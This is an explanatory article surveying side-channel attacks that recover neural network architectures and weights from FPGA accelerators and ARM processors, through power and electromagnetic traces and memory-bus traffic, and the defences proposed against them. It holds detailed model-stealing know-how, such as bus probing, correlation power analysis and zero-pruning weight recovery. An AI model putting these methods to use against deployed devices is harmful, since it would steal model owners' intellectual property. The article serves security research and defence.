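# How neural network architectures are recovered from FPGAs and ARM processors: physical, software and shared-hardware attacks

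## What the attackers look for and where neural networks run

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Its architecture is the number, order, types and sizes of those layers. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training and applies inside the layers. Companies often keep both secret, even when they sell devices that run the network or let customers send it inputs over the internet. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about the network because the chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and memory reads vary with what it computes. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, report that researchers have used physical signals to recover architectures and weights since 2018. Other researchers have worked only from the outputs that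 a model returns to customers.

### Layers and hyperparameters

Three types of layer do most of the work in the networks that these attacks target.

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear activation function. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; the usual alternatives are sigmoid, tanh and softmax. A layer of Nᵢ neurons that follows a layer of Nᵢ₋₁ neurons needs Nᵢ₋₁ × Nᵢ multiplications. A network with only fully connected layers is a multilayer perceptron.

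A convolutional layer processes its input one small patch at a time. A filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and sums the products. These sums form a new grid called a feature map. The stride is the number of steps the filter moves each time, and padding is a border of zeros around the input that lets the filter reach the edges. Each filter produces its own feature map, so a layer with 16 filters has an output 16 maps deep. Networks with such layers are called convolutional neural networks and are the usual choice for images.

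A pooling layer shrinks a feature map, usually by keeping only the largest number in each small window. It has a window size and a stride but no weights.

A hyperparameter, in what follows, is one number or choice that fixes a layer. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues, in *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, a paper from 2021, list the structural secrets of a network:

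- the number of layers and the type of each
- the activation function of each layer
- the number of neurons in each fully connected layer
- the filter size and stride of each convolutional and pooling layer
- the number of filters in each convolutional layer
- the connections between layers, which may run in sequence or skip ahead

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker guessing by brute force would face 5.4 × 10¹² candidate architectures for VGG16, a widely used image classifier.

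Two formulas narrow the search, because they tie the hyperparameters to quantities that an attacker may be able to observe. Let Wᵢ₋₁ be the width of a square input, F the width of the filter, P the padding and S the stride. The width of the output is then

Wᵢ = (Wᵢ₋₁ − F + 2P) / S + 1

With Dᵢ₋₁ as the depth of the input and Dᵢ as the number of filters, the layer performs

multiplications = Wᵢ² × F² × Dᵢ₋₁ × Dᵢ

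The second formula follows from the sliding motion. There are Wᵢ² positions, each position takes F² × Dᵢ₋₁ multiplications, and the layer repeats this for each of its Dᵢ filters.

Suppose a convolutional layer with 16 filters of size 3 × 3, stride 1 and padding 1 receives a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three channels for red, green and blue. The output width is (32 − 3 + 2) / 1 + 1 = 32, and the layer performs 32² × 3² × 3 × 16 = 442,368 multiplications. A pooling layer with a 2 × 2 window and stride 2 then halves the width and height to 16, which leaves 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers. A final fully connected layer with ten neurons needs 40,960 multiplications, less than a tenth as many as the convolutional layer. On a device that takes longer for more multiplications, the two layers would be easy to tell apart.

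However, the multiplication count alone does not determine the hyperparameters. Sixteen filters of size 6 × 6 with stride 2 and padding 2 would turn the same image into an output 16 wide, and 16² × 6² × 3 × 16 is again 442,368. Attackers choose between such candidates using the output width, if they can see it, or assumptions about common design choices. In *SoK*, a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) found that every architecture attack they surveyed assumed square filters, and most assumed a stride of 1 or 2. They consider these assumptions reasonable for common networks but risky for unusual ones. They also showed that the signal can contain more information than the count. A 3 × 4 filter and a 4 × 3 filter need the same number of multiplications on a square image, but they produced visibly different electromagnetic traces on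 a Xilinx FPGA board.

### Why anyone would steal an architecture

Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe a trained model as intellectual property produced through large-scale data collection, careful architecture design and long tuning. They cite an estimate that training models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 costs over $100 million. That figure is a poor measure of what an architecture alone is worth, since a thief who has only the architecture must still find data and pay for the training.

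Stealing the architecture saves an attacker design work. Horváth and colleagues give two further motives. Many deployed networks use a published architecture with publicly available weights, so an attacker who identifies the architecture may be able to download a working substitute. The architecture also helps an attacker recover the weights, since every weight-recovery method in their review either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already has it. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) give two reasons why a competitor might steal a network instead of training its own: it may lack the training data, and complex architectures leave too many values to tune. A lack of training data is a better reason to steal the weights than to steal the architecture.

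Researchers disagree about how secret architectures are in practice. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019), in *MaskedNet*, treat the network's design as typically public and the weights as the secret. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, also assume that the attacker knows the structure, because many image-processing systems use a standard network such as VGG or ResNet. Horváth and colleagues point out that many leading models are closed-source and usually modify common architectures. The secret may then be limited to which standard network a product uses and what its designers changed.

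Attackers may also target the network's weights or its input, which are easy to confuse with the architecture. Méndez Real and Salvador call the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer and the activation function "macro-parameters", and the weights and biases "micro-parameters". The input a user gives the network, such as a medical scan, may be private even if the whole network is public.

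The remaining goal is a functional copy of the network. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, define a substitute model as one that an adversary trains to mimic the target, and fidelity as how closely it matches. High fidelity is weak evidence that the two share a structure, since networks with different layers can give the same answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used a substitute model to craft inputs that fool the target, and found that the type, number and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference to their success. An attacker who wants to fool the target this way therefore has little need of its true architecture.

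### The machines

How much an attacker can learn about a network depends on the hardware that runs it. The simplest case is a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor found in household devices and sensors. Batina and colleagues worked with an ARM Cortex-M3, a 32-bit processor designed by ARM. Such a chip runs a program one step at a time, so it computes the first layer neuron by neuron, then the second, and so on. A recording of its activity follows the same order. Horváth and colleagues note that on less powerful processors, an attacker can often count the layers directly in the recording.

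An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure after manufacture, in less than a second according to Zhang and colleagues. An FPGA loaded with an accelerator, a circuit built to run neural networks quickly, does many calculations at once. The accelerator of Dubey and colleagues, which recognises handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, performs up to 1,024 additions in parallel and classifies an image in about 3,000 clock cycles, or roughly one cycle per neuron. Individual multiplications therefore don't stand out in the signal, and Horváth and colleagues say that even counting the layers is often impossible on FPGAs and graphics processors.

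Most FPGA accelerators use a separate memory chip and a host processor, both of which matter for the attacks. The weights of a large network do not fit on the FPGA, so the accelerator fetches them from the memory chip (DRAM), and the traffic between the two chips can be visible from outside. Dubey and colleagues avoided this exposure by using a network with single-bit weights that fit entirely on the FPGA. The host processor, often an ARM core in the same package as the FPGA, prepares the work. On the board that Zhang and colleagues used, the FPGA waits before each layer while the host passes the layer's configuration and weights to memory. Power use dips during this wait, which marks the boundary between layers.

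The boundaries are less clear on other designs. In *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Tian, Moini and colleagues studied an accelerator that runs instructions in groups. One layer may need several groups, and the ARM host does some of the computation itself. ARM processors in this literature therefore either run the whole network or assist an FPGA.

Cloud companies also rent out FPGAs. AWS offers machines with up to eight of them (*Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*), which succeed the F1 machines mentioned in papers from 2021. In 2025 it extended the service to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available*). A cloud customer cannot attach a probe to the chip, so researchers worry instead about multi-tenant FPGAs, which run several customers' circuits at once in separate regions. The regions have no logical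 connection, but they share one power supply, so a circuit in one region can sense the voltage drops that a busy neighbour causes. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had found no cloud provider that offered such sharing, so they tested their attack on a development board.

### Side channels and how to read them

A side channel is information that a computation gives away unintentionally through its timing, power use, radiation or memory accesses. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) explain in *Introduction to differential power analysis* why power use carries information. Transistors consume power when they switch, and different operations use different circuits, so an addition may draw a different amount of power than a memory read. Power use also depends on the data, since more transistors may switch when a processor adds two large numbers than when it adds 1 and 0. To record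 power use, an experimenter can place a resistor in the chip's ground line and measure the voltage across it with an oscilloscope, millions of times a second. Each recording is called a trace. An antenna near the chip can record an electromagnetic trace in a similar way.

In simple power analysis (SPA), an attacker identifies operations from the visible shape of one or a few traces. Batina and colleagues illustrate it with RSA, an encryption method. A straightforward RSA program goes through the secret key bit by bit, squaring a number for each bit and also performing a multiplication if the bit is 1. The two operations look different in the trace, so an observer who sees "square, multiply, square, square, multiply" can read off 1, 0, 1. For a neural network, the visible shapes are layers, neurons and activation functions, so SPA is well suited to recovering architectures. Where the shapes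 are hard to interpret, attackers add profiling, in which they first record known networks on a similar device to learn what each kind of layer looks like, then compare the target's traces with those recordings.

Correlation power analysis (CPA) looks for a secret number whose effect is too faint to see in any single trace. Brier, Clavier and Olivier introduced it for encryption keys in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*. CPA needs a leakage model, an assumed link between the data and the signal. The simplest is the Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits in a value. For example, 9 is 1001 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. The paper uses a more general model, in which power use rises linearly with the Hamming distance, plus noise. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that flip when the chip goes from a fixed earlier value to the new one. If the earlier value is zero,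 the Hamming distance equals the Hamming weight.

Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight that the attacker knows is 3, 5 or 7. The attacker sends in 1, 3, 5 and 9, measures the chip's power draw each time, and calculates the Hamming weight of each product under each guess.

| Input | Measured power | Guess 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
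| 5 | 18.1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 17.9 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.997 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The predictions for 3 follow the measurements much more closely than those for the other guesses, so the weight is 3. If 6 had been among the candidates, it would have tied with 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing the Hamming weight. Real attacks run into the same kind of ambiguity.

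On FPGAs, attackers usually replace the Hamming weight with the Hamming distance between a new value and the one it overwrites. Dubey and colleagues used this distance to guess four single-bit weights at a time, which gives 16 candidates. The correct guess passed their 99.99% confidence threshold after about 45,000 measurements, although they report success with only 200 traces in their abstract. The negative of the correct guess also stood out, as they had expected. Such an attack requires knowing when each multiplication happens, so CPA normally depends on SPA or profiling to recover the architecture first. When the signal is electromagnetic, SPA and CPA are called SEMA and CEMA.

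### How Tian and colleagues group the earlier attacks

Tian and colleagues briefly survey earlier work in their 2021 paper, which presents an attack that measures another user's power use on a shared FPGA. They write that attacks that recover architectures from FPGAs generally require physical access, and that attackers have used electromagnetic signals on ARM processors. Software attacks either abuse the prediction API, the interface through which customers send inputs to a model, or analyse the model's outputs and confidence values, the probabilities it returns with its labels. Tian and colleagues contrast all of these with remote attacks on multi-tenant FPGAs.

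The map sorts attacks well by the access they need, but it is misleading as a list of works that recovered an architecture. Only one of the five works that Tian and colleagues cite for the older approaches clearly did so. In that study, Batina and colleagues recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, the activation functions and the weights.

In the two examples of physical access to FPGAs, the attackers sought secrets other than the architecture. Dubey and colleagues recovered weights and assumed that the network's design was already known. Wei and colleagues recovered input images, and their attacker must know the first layer's filter size and number of feature maps in advance. Horváth and colleagues list several physical attacks that did recover architectures from FPGAs, the earliest from 2020.

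The software examples come no closer to recovering a network's architecture. Tian and colleagues' example of prediction API abuse is *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which aimed to produce a model that agrees with the target on nearly all inputs. The attacks obtained the exact parameters in some cases and the type of model in some, such as whether it was a logistic regression or a decision tree, but not the number of layers. For attacks that use outputs and confidence values, Tian and colleagues cite Papernot and colleagues, whose attacker sees only the label, without confidence values, and picks the substitute model's architecture without knowing the target's.

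Tian and colleagues, who describe the remote attacks more carefully, knew of three that targeted neural networks on shared FPGAs. In one, by Boutros and colleagues, a hostile user of the same FPGA disturbed the voltage but failed to reduce the network's accuracy. In another, Moini and colleagues recovered input images from a network whose architecture they knew. Only the attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh recovered an architecture. It is doubtful that this attack counts as remote, because the attacker must control the inputs and see the traffic to external memory, and Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker as having complete control of the board.

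## Reading memory traffic between an FPGA and its memory chip

In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks through Side-Channel Information Leaks*, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) recovered network architectures from the addresses and timing of an accelerator's memory reads and writes, without measuring power or radiation. Each layer's weights and output pass between the accelerator and the memory chip, so the order and amount of this traffic closely reflect the architecture.

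### Who can see the traffic

A set of wires called a bus joins the accelerator to its memory chip. Each request on the bus consists of an address, a command to read or write, and the data. Someone who holds the device can attach a probe to these wires. Che and Wang (2022), in *DNNCloak*, describe an attacker who records only the command and address lines. The attack works even though they assume that the host processor and the accelerator are trustworthy and that all data on the bus is encrypted.

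Ordinary memory encryption scrambles the data but leaves the addresses and commands unencrypted, because the memory chip needs them to find the right cells and perform the right operation. It also does little to change how much data moves or when. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, concludes that hiding the access pattern requires separate protection. It also notes that some newer processors have their memory stacked inside the same package, which leaves no exposed bus to probe.

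In the attack by Hua and colleagues, the attacker also feeds inputs to the accelerator and therefore knows the image size. Every later calculation of the architecture starts from that size.

### Finding the layers in the trace

Each layer writes its output feature maps to memory, and the next layer reads them back as its input. A read from a recently written address is called a read-after-write dependency. When the accelerator stops writing to a region and starts reading from it, one layer has ended and the next has started. An attacker can count these changes to find the number of layers.

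The same record lets the attacker sort the traffic by type. The accelerator reads the weights but never writes them, since they don't change while the network runs. It reads a layer's input feature maps and writes its output feature maps. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that each kind of data occupies one continuous stretch of memory, so the length of each stretch shows how many numbers it holds.

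Che and Wang found two more clues to the boundaries between layers. Each new layer reads its weights from a new range of addresses, which appears as a jump in the trace. Layers also access memory at different rates. In Che and Wang's tests, convolutional layers averaged about 95 accesses per millisecond and pooling layers about 32.

Read-after-write dependencies also reveal connections that skip or branch. Hua and colleagues showed this on SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier built from eight "fire modules". In each module, a small convolutional layer feeds two others side by side, and the module joins their outputs. An accelerator runs the three layers one after another, but in the trace two layers read the same earlier output, which reveals the branch. SqueezeNet also has three bypass paths, each of which adds the output of one module to the output of a later one. For this addition, the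 accelerator must read back a feature map that it wrote several layers earlier. Hua and colleagues assumed that the accelerator performs the addition as a separate step, as the software frameworks Caffe and TensorFlow do. A design that merged the addition into another layer might leave a different trace.

The method depends on an accelerator that works through the network one layer at a time. It is harder to apply to graphics processors. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single convolutional layer on a graphics processor can become more than ten small programs, and a typical network between 65 and 1,500, which makes even the number of layers hard to determine. The processor also reuses data, which removes some accesses from the bus, and adds temporary traffic of its own.

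### From traffic volumes to layer sizes

Once the attacker has separated the layers, the traffic gives three numbers for each convolutional layer. In the notation used earlier, with W for width, D for depth and F for filter width, these are:

input values = Wᵢ₋₁² × Dᵢ₋₁

output values = Wᵢ² × Dᵢ

weights = F² × Dᵢ₋₁ × Dᵢ

The attacker already knows the input's width and depth from the supplied image or the previous layer. That leaves two equations for three unknowns: the filter width, the number of filters and the output width. The stride and padding are also unknown, and so is any pooling, because the accelerator may pool the result before writing it to memory. Still, all of these must be whole numbers and satisfy the output-width formula, which rules out most combinations.

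A layer's running time rises with its number of multiplications, so Hua and colleagues also discarded candidates whose multiplication count didn't fit the measured time. They then carried each remaining candidate forward as a possible input to the next layer.

### Twenty-four versions of AlexNet

This analysis still leaves some ambiguity about AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. The table gives Hua and colleagues' candidates for each of these layers, with the number of weights worked out from the sizes. The first candidate for each layer matches the real AlexNet.

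| Layer | Filters | Stride | Padding | Pooling window and stride | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 of 11 × 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 34,848 |
| 1 | 96 of 11 × 11 | 4 | 2 | 4 × 4, stride 2 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 34,848 |
| 2 | 256 of 5 × 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 614,400 |
| 2 | 64 of 10 × 10 | 1 | 4 | none | 26 × 26 × 64 | 614,400 |
| 3 | 384 of 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 | none | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
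| 3 | 384 of 6 × 6 | 2 | 2 | none | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| 4 | 384 of 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 | none | 13 × 13 × 384 | 1,327,104 |
| 5 | 256 of 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 884,736 |
| 5 | 64 of 6 × 6 | 1 | 2 | none | 12 × 12 × 64 | 884,736 |
| 5 | 1,024 of 3 × 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 2, stride 2 | 3 × 3 × 1,024 | 3,538,944 |
| 5 | 1,024 of 3 × 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 × 4, stride 1 | 3 × 3 × 1,024 | 3,538,944 |
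| 5 | 1,024 of 3 × 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 3 × 3 × 1,024 | 3,538,944 |
| 5 | 576 of 2 × 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 × 3, stride 3 | 4 × 4 × 576 | 884,736 |

Two possible structures for the second layer, whose input is 27 numbers wide and 96 deep, have the same number of weights and write the same number of values. With 256 filters of size 5 × 5, the layer has 5² × 96 × 256 = 614,400 weights and writes 13² × 256 = 43,264 values after pooling. With 64 filters of size 10 × 10 and no pooling, it has 10² × 96 × 64 = 614,400 weights and writes 26² × 64 = 43,264 values. The first structure needs about 448 million multiplications and the second about 415 million, but this 7% difference was evidently too small for Hua and colleagues to exclude either.

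The form of the second layer determines the form of the third. A 13 × 13 input to the third layer requires 3 × 3 filters, and a 26 × 26 input requires 6 × 6 filters with a stride of 2. Both versions of the third layer have the same number of weights, outputs and multiplications, so more precise timing would not distinguish them. The fourth layer has only one possible form. With two options for the first layer, two for the second and third together, and six for the fifth, there are 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possible networks.

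However, three of the six options for the fifth layer look wrong. They have 1,024 filters of size 3 × 3, which would give the layer four times as many weights as the real one. An attacker who measured the volume of the weights exactly could rule out these three, leaving 12 candidates.

To choose among the 24 candidates, Hua and colleagues trained every one and compared how often each put the correct label first on images held back from training. The scores ran from 46.5% to 58.8%. The real AlexNet scored 57.3%, and three of the false candidates did better. Training can therefore weed out poor candidates, but it doesn't identify the true architecture. A competitor who only wants a good design can use the top scorer, but an attacker who plans to recover the weights next needs the true architecture, because the weights belong to its layers.

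### Repeated modules in SqueezeNet

SqueezeNet had fewer candidate architectures than its depth suggests. Hua and colleagues found nine possible configurations for its first layer, 12 for the fire modules and two for its last convolutional layer. They counted 329 valid combinations, which made it impractical to train every candidate in full.

They then assumed that all eight fire modules have the same structure, because designers usually build large networks by repeating one block. This left only one possible configuration for the modules and the last layer, and nine candidate networks that differed only in their first layer. To rank the candidates, they trained each one for three passes over the data. SqueezeNet's designers had used about 70, but the candidates' scores already differed clearly after three.

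Narrowing the list to nine candidates depends on the assumption about the modules. That assumption is reasonable for a network that follows common practice, but if a company varied its modules from one to the next, the attacker would have many more candidates.

### What zero pruning reveals about weights

Hua and colleagues also described a way to learn about weights, but it works only on accelerators that use zero pruning. ReLU leaves many zeros in the feature maps, and these accelerators save time by not writing them to memory. Anyone who watches the writes can then tell whether a given output is zero.

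Suppose the attacker sends an image in which every pixel is zero except one, with value x. An output that depends on that pixel equals ReLU(w × x + b), where w is the weight and b the bias. The attacker raises x step by step, and the output disappears from the traffic when x reaches 4. At that point 4w + b = 0, so w = −b/4. The attacker doesn't know b, but repeating the procedure for other pixels gives each weight as a multiple of b. This requires far closer control of the inputs than recovering the layer sizes does.

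Pruning also makes the layer sizes harder to recover. If the accelerator leaves out the zeros, the traffic volume no longer equals the number of values in the layer. *SparseLock* (2023), which proposes a defence for accelerators, reports that attacks based on traffic volume fail on compressed networks and on sparse ones, in which many weights are zero. Researchers have since built an attack for such networks, called HuffDuff, so pruning and compression are weak defences.

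### How much access and data the attack needs

In *CSI NN*, the conference version of their paper on ARM processors, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) object that this attack needs access to both the memory bus and the owner's training data.

The objection about access is sound, because the method requires an exact record of addresses, commands and times, which a customer who only sends inputs over the internet cannot collect. Hua and colleagues also did not show that a thief could probe a finished product, since they recorded the traffic with a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit added to the design. However, the attack needs nothing from inside the accelerator, and product designers encrypt memory because they expect someone to probe the bus.

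The objection about training data applies only to ranking the candidate architectures. Hua and colleagues obtained the 24 candidates for AlexNet and the nine for SqueezeNet from traffic, timing and arithmetic, without labelled images. An attacker without the original images might rank the candidates on a similar public collection, although the order could then change. Even with suitable data, the original AlexNet ranked fourth, so having the data doesn't guarantee that an attacker will identify the right architecture.

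Later researchers tried to carry out attacks with less access. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an attack that uses only how busy the memory bus is over time, without individual addresses. One classifier finds the layer boundaries and another estimates each layer's dimensions. In a master's thesis, Cieslewicz argues that earlier attacks assume too much access to the target and turns to mobile chips whose processors share one memory. When one processor uses the memory heavily, the others have to wait, and the attack gets its information from this contention. Neither attack has the exact data volumes that the AlexNet calculation needed.

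### Looking inside dataflow accelerators

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) instead used more detailed observations. A dataflow accelerator is a grid of small processing elements that each have a little memory and pass values directly to their neighbours, which reduces accesses to a larger on-chip buffer. The paper studied two common designs. In a weight-stationary design, each element keeps a weight until it has finished all the multiplications that use it. In an output-stationary design, each element keeps one output value until its sum is complete.

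The attacker counts the weights, inputs and outputs that move between the buffer and the grid, recording totals for each layer and cycle-by-cycle counts for a short period at the start. For output-stationary designs, the attacker also needs the addresses of the first two weight reads. Writes from the buffer to main memory reveal the pooling. Most of this traffic never leaves the chip, so the attacker needs a hardware Trojan, a microscopic probe on the chip's internal wires, or control of software that can read the accelerator's performance counters.

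The extra detail settles the ambiguity in AlexNet's second layer. Weerasena and Mishra observed 614,400 weight reads on a weight-stationary accelerator with four rows of 12 elements. Such a design reads each weight once and the input is 96 deep, so the filter width squared times the number of filters (F² × Dᵢ) is 614,400 / 96 = 6,400. Excluding filters one pixel wide, nine combinations of filter width and number satisfy this, including the 5 × 5 and 10 × 10 options.

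The attacker then checks each of the nine against the first few cycles:

- Each row holds ten weights at the start. The design never splits a filter row that would fit, so filters 4 or 8 wide are impossible.
- The accelerator takes 27 cycles to work through one row of the output, which is therefore 27 wide before any pooling.
- In the second cycle, only two new input values arrive in each row, because the elements pass the others along. If the filter were 10 wide, this would mean a stride of 2, and the output-width formula would then require a padding of 17.5.
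- If the filter is 5 wide, the row holds weights for two input channels. Two new values then mean one per channel, so the stride is 1 and the padding 2.

The same tests exclude every other combination. Fully connected layers are much simpler to recover. The number of input reads equals the number of input neurons, the number of output writes equals the number of output neurons, and the number of weight reads equals the product of the two. For AlexNet's first fully connected layer, these counts were 9,216, 4,096 and 37,748,736.

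Weerasena and Mishra tested LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2 on three sizes of each design in a simulator. In every case they ended with only the correct architecture. They also built two small weight-stationary accelerators on a Lattice FPGA, with two hardware Trojans to count the traffic, and got the same result in all ten rounds for each network. They did not run the output-stationary designs on real hardware.

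They compare their one candidate for AlexNet with the 24 that Hua and colleagues found, but the two attackers see very different things. Theirs watches the inside of the chip and knows the accelerator's layout and how it assigns work to the elements. They also assume that every hidden layer uses ReLU, that pooling has no padding, and that small pooling windows are more likely than large ones. The method does not apply directly to networks with sparse layers. The results show that Hua and colleagues were left with 24 candidates because of what they could observe, since a closer look at the same network leaves only one.

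### Hiding the access pattern

The most thorough defence is Oblivious RAM, which Goldreich and Ostrovsky invented for ordinary programs. It keeps moving data to new addresses and adds dummy accesses, so that the visible access pattern is unrelated to the real one. Lee and colleagues note that it comes with a theoretical guarantee but greatly increases the delay of each access and the amount of traffic. Che and Wang also consider the overhead too high for neural networks, because they move so much data.

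*TENNOR* (2026), a system for running networks privately, defines a computation as oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input and fixed parameters. An accelerator that processes every image the same way and doesn't prune zeros already meets this definition for the images. Its accesses can still reveal the network's architecture, because the definition lets them depend on anything that counts as public. A company that wants to hide its layers therefore has to treat their sizes as secret.

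Designers have therefore looked for methods with less overhead that disguise only the clues most useful to an attacker. Lee and colleagues describe defences that shuffle accesses around the layer boundaries, split layers into smaller ones, or add dummy requests. Shuffling alone is weak because, as Che and Wang argue, the accelerator still has to read back what it wrote, so many read-after-write dependencies remain visible wherever the data is stored.

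Che and Wang's defence, DNNCloak, splits convolutional layers into a random number of parts, so that an observer counts too many layers. It keeps a random share of each feature map on the chip, which makes the traffic volumes misleading, and adds dummy accesses to pooling layers so that their traffic looks as heavy as that of convolutional layers. They report that the number of memory cycles can fall to 86% of an unprotected network's. Splitting layers adds traffic, but keeping data on the chip removes some, though this requires extra on-chip memory, which is scarce in small accelerators.

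Another approach keeps the original architecture secret by replacing the network with a different one that computes the same answers. Lee and colleagues report that an attacker who copies the disguised architecture ends up with a less accurate network. Che and Wang reply that the disguised network is still worth stealing, since it works as well as the original. Who is right depends on what the attacker takes. An attacker who copies only the layers and trains them afresh may do badly, but one who also obtains the weights has a working copy.

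*NeuroPlug* (2024) describes a defence against both volume and timing attacks. The defence cuts each layer's data into tiles, compresses them and packs them into bins, leaving a random amount of empty space in each bin. Every bin takes the same time to process, so an observer sees steady traffic with few signs of where a layer begins. The design must also space out weight reads, because the rate at which the accelerator rereads a filter would otherwise reveal the size of the input.

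Lee and colleagues caution that lightweight defences often lack a theoretical guarantee, and that tests against known attacks are weaker evidence than a proof. Most of these defences also protect only traffic to external memory, leaving exposed the on-chip traffic that Weerasena and Mishra used. *TENNOR* describes a similar gap in secure processors, where early work hid accesses to external memory and later systems had to hide internal accesses too. For dataflow accelerators, Weerasena and Mishra suggest adding dummy operations and decoy data paths, varying numerical precision and storing weights in random order, but they tested none of these.

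## Measuring power and electromagnetic signals from FPGA accelerators

An attacker who cannot reach the memory bus can still measure the chip with a probe on its power supply or an antenna held close to it. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches an antenna to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its neural network. The resulting trace records only how active the chip is from moment to moment, without addresses or data volumes, so the attacker has to work out the layers from that activity.

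### Why parallel hardware is harder to read

On a microcontroller, each neuron has its own stretch of the trace, but an accelerator computes many neurons at once, so the trace shows only the sum of their activity. An accelerator also overlaps different steps of the calculation. *AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, 2023) describes this for NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator. NVDLA adds up products while it is still multiplying, adds the biases as soon as sums arrive, and sometimes fetches data from memory at the same time. The Linux system running alongside it also adds noise.

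The attacker can't see individual neurons, but the layer as a whole remains visible. Its duration still reflects the number of multiplications, and a pooling layer draws less power than other layers. Large layers also produce a repeating pattern, because the accelerator has to divide the work into rounds, which the attacker may be able to count. An accelerator that computes eight neurons at a time needs 63 rounds for a layer of 500 neurons.

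How much a trace reveals depends on the accelerator. Potluri and Koushanfar use the degree of parallelism as one criterion for sorting attacks in their survey of neural network hardware. Horváth and colleagues list 16 physical attacks that recovered something about an architecture, six of them on FPGAs. Two of the six rank known architectures by how well they fit the trace, which can identify a standard network but not a new design. The other four recovered the number and types of layers, and two of those also recovered filter sizes.

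### Binarized networks

Three of these four attacks targeted binarized networks, in which each weight and each hidden neuron's output has one of only two values. Multiplying two such values takes a single logic operation, which keeps the hardware small. Binarization also helps an attacker who goes on to recover the weights, because each has only two possible values.

In *DeepEM* (2020), Yu and colleagues used electromagnetic traces to attack a binarized convolutional network on an FPGA. According to Horváth and colleagues, the attacker knows the network's inputs and recovers the number and types of its layers. Gupta and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues had to guess several parameters and ended up with more than one candidate network. Yu and colleagues designed the accelerator themselves, so their results may not carry over to commercial ones.

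DeepEM then used specially crafted inputs to build substitute models. In the 2025 journal version of *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay report that these substitutes had good accuracy in experiments on networks such as LeNet and AlexNet. A substitute can be accurate without sharing the target's layers, so the evidence that DeepEM recovers architectures comes from the traces.

In *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information* (2021), Ito, Homma and colleagues generated their target with the open-source tool GUINNESS and Xilinx's commercial SDSoC. (Some reviews cite this paper under another author's name, Yli-Mäyry.) They identified the layers from a single electromagnetic trace and then recovered secret weights. Horváth and colleagues add that the attack also recovers the filter sizes and requires the attacker to know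 the inputs.

Since one trace was enough, the differences between layers must have stood out from the noise without averaging over many runs. The choice of target also matters because anyone can run the same tools, so an attacker could generate practice networks and learn what their layers look like in a trace.

Both results seem to conflict with Horváth and colleagues' remark that even counting the layers is often impossible on FPGAs. The hardware may explain the difference, since both attacks targeted accelerators for binarized networks, which are much simpler than general-purpose accelerators.

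### Recovering hyperparameters from NVDLA

NVDLA is closer to what an attacker would find in a real product, since NVIDIA includes it in several Jetson Xavier computers. Gupta and colleagues measured the smallest version of NVDLA on an FPGA rather than in a Jetson. The FPGA was on the SASEBO-GIII, a board for side-channel research, and also held a small processor running Linux. Their attacker has physical access to the device and can study other networks on similar hardware beforehand, but does not know the target's architecture.

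Gupta and colleagues sampled the FPGA's supply voltage two billion times a second. A run of a four-layer network takes about half a second, too long for their oscilloscope to store at that rate, so they repeated the run and recorded a later part each time. Low-frequency noise made pooling layers hard to see until they filtered out frequencies below 35 MHz.

The attack starts by recording the whole run at a lower sampling rate. For LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues saw three large peaks, which came from convolutional and fully connected layers. They then recorded the interesting parts at the full rate. In these recordings, a convolutional layer appears as distinct, evenly spaced peaks, and a fully connected layer appears as a continuous run of finer peaks. A pooling layer is much fainter than either.
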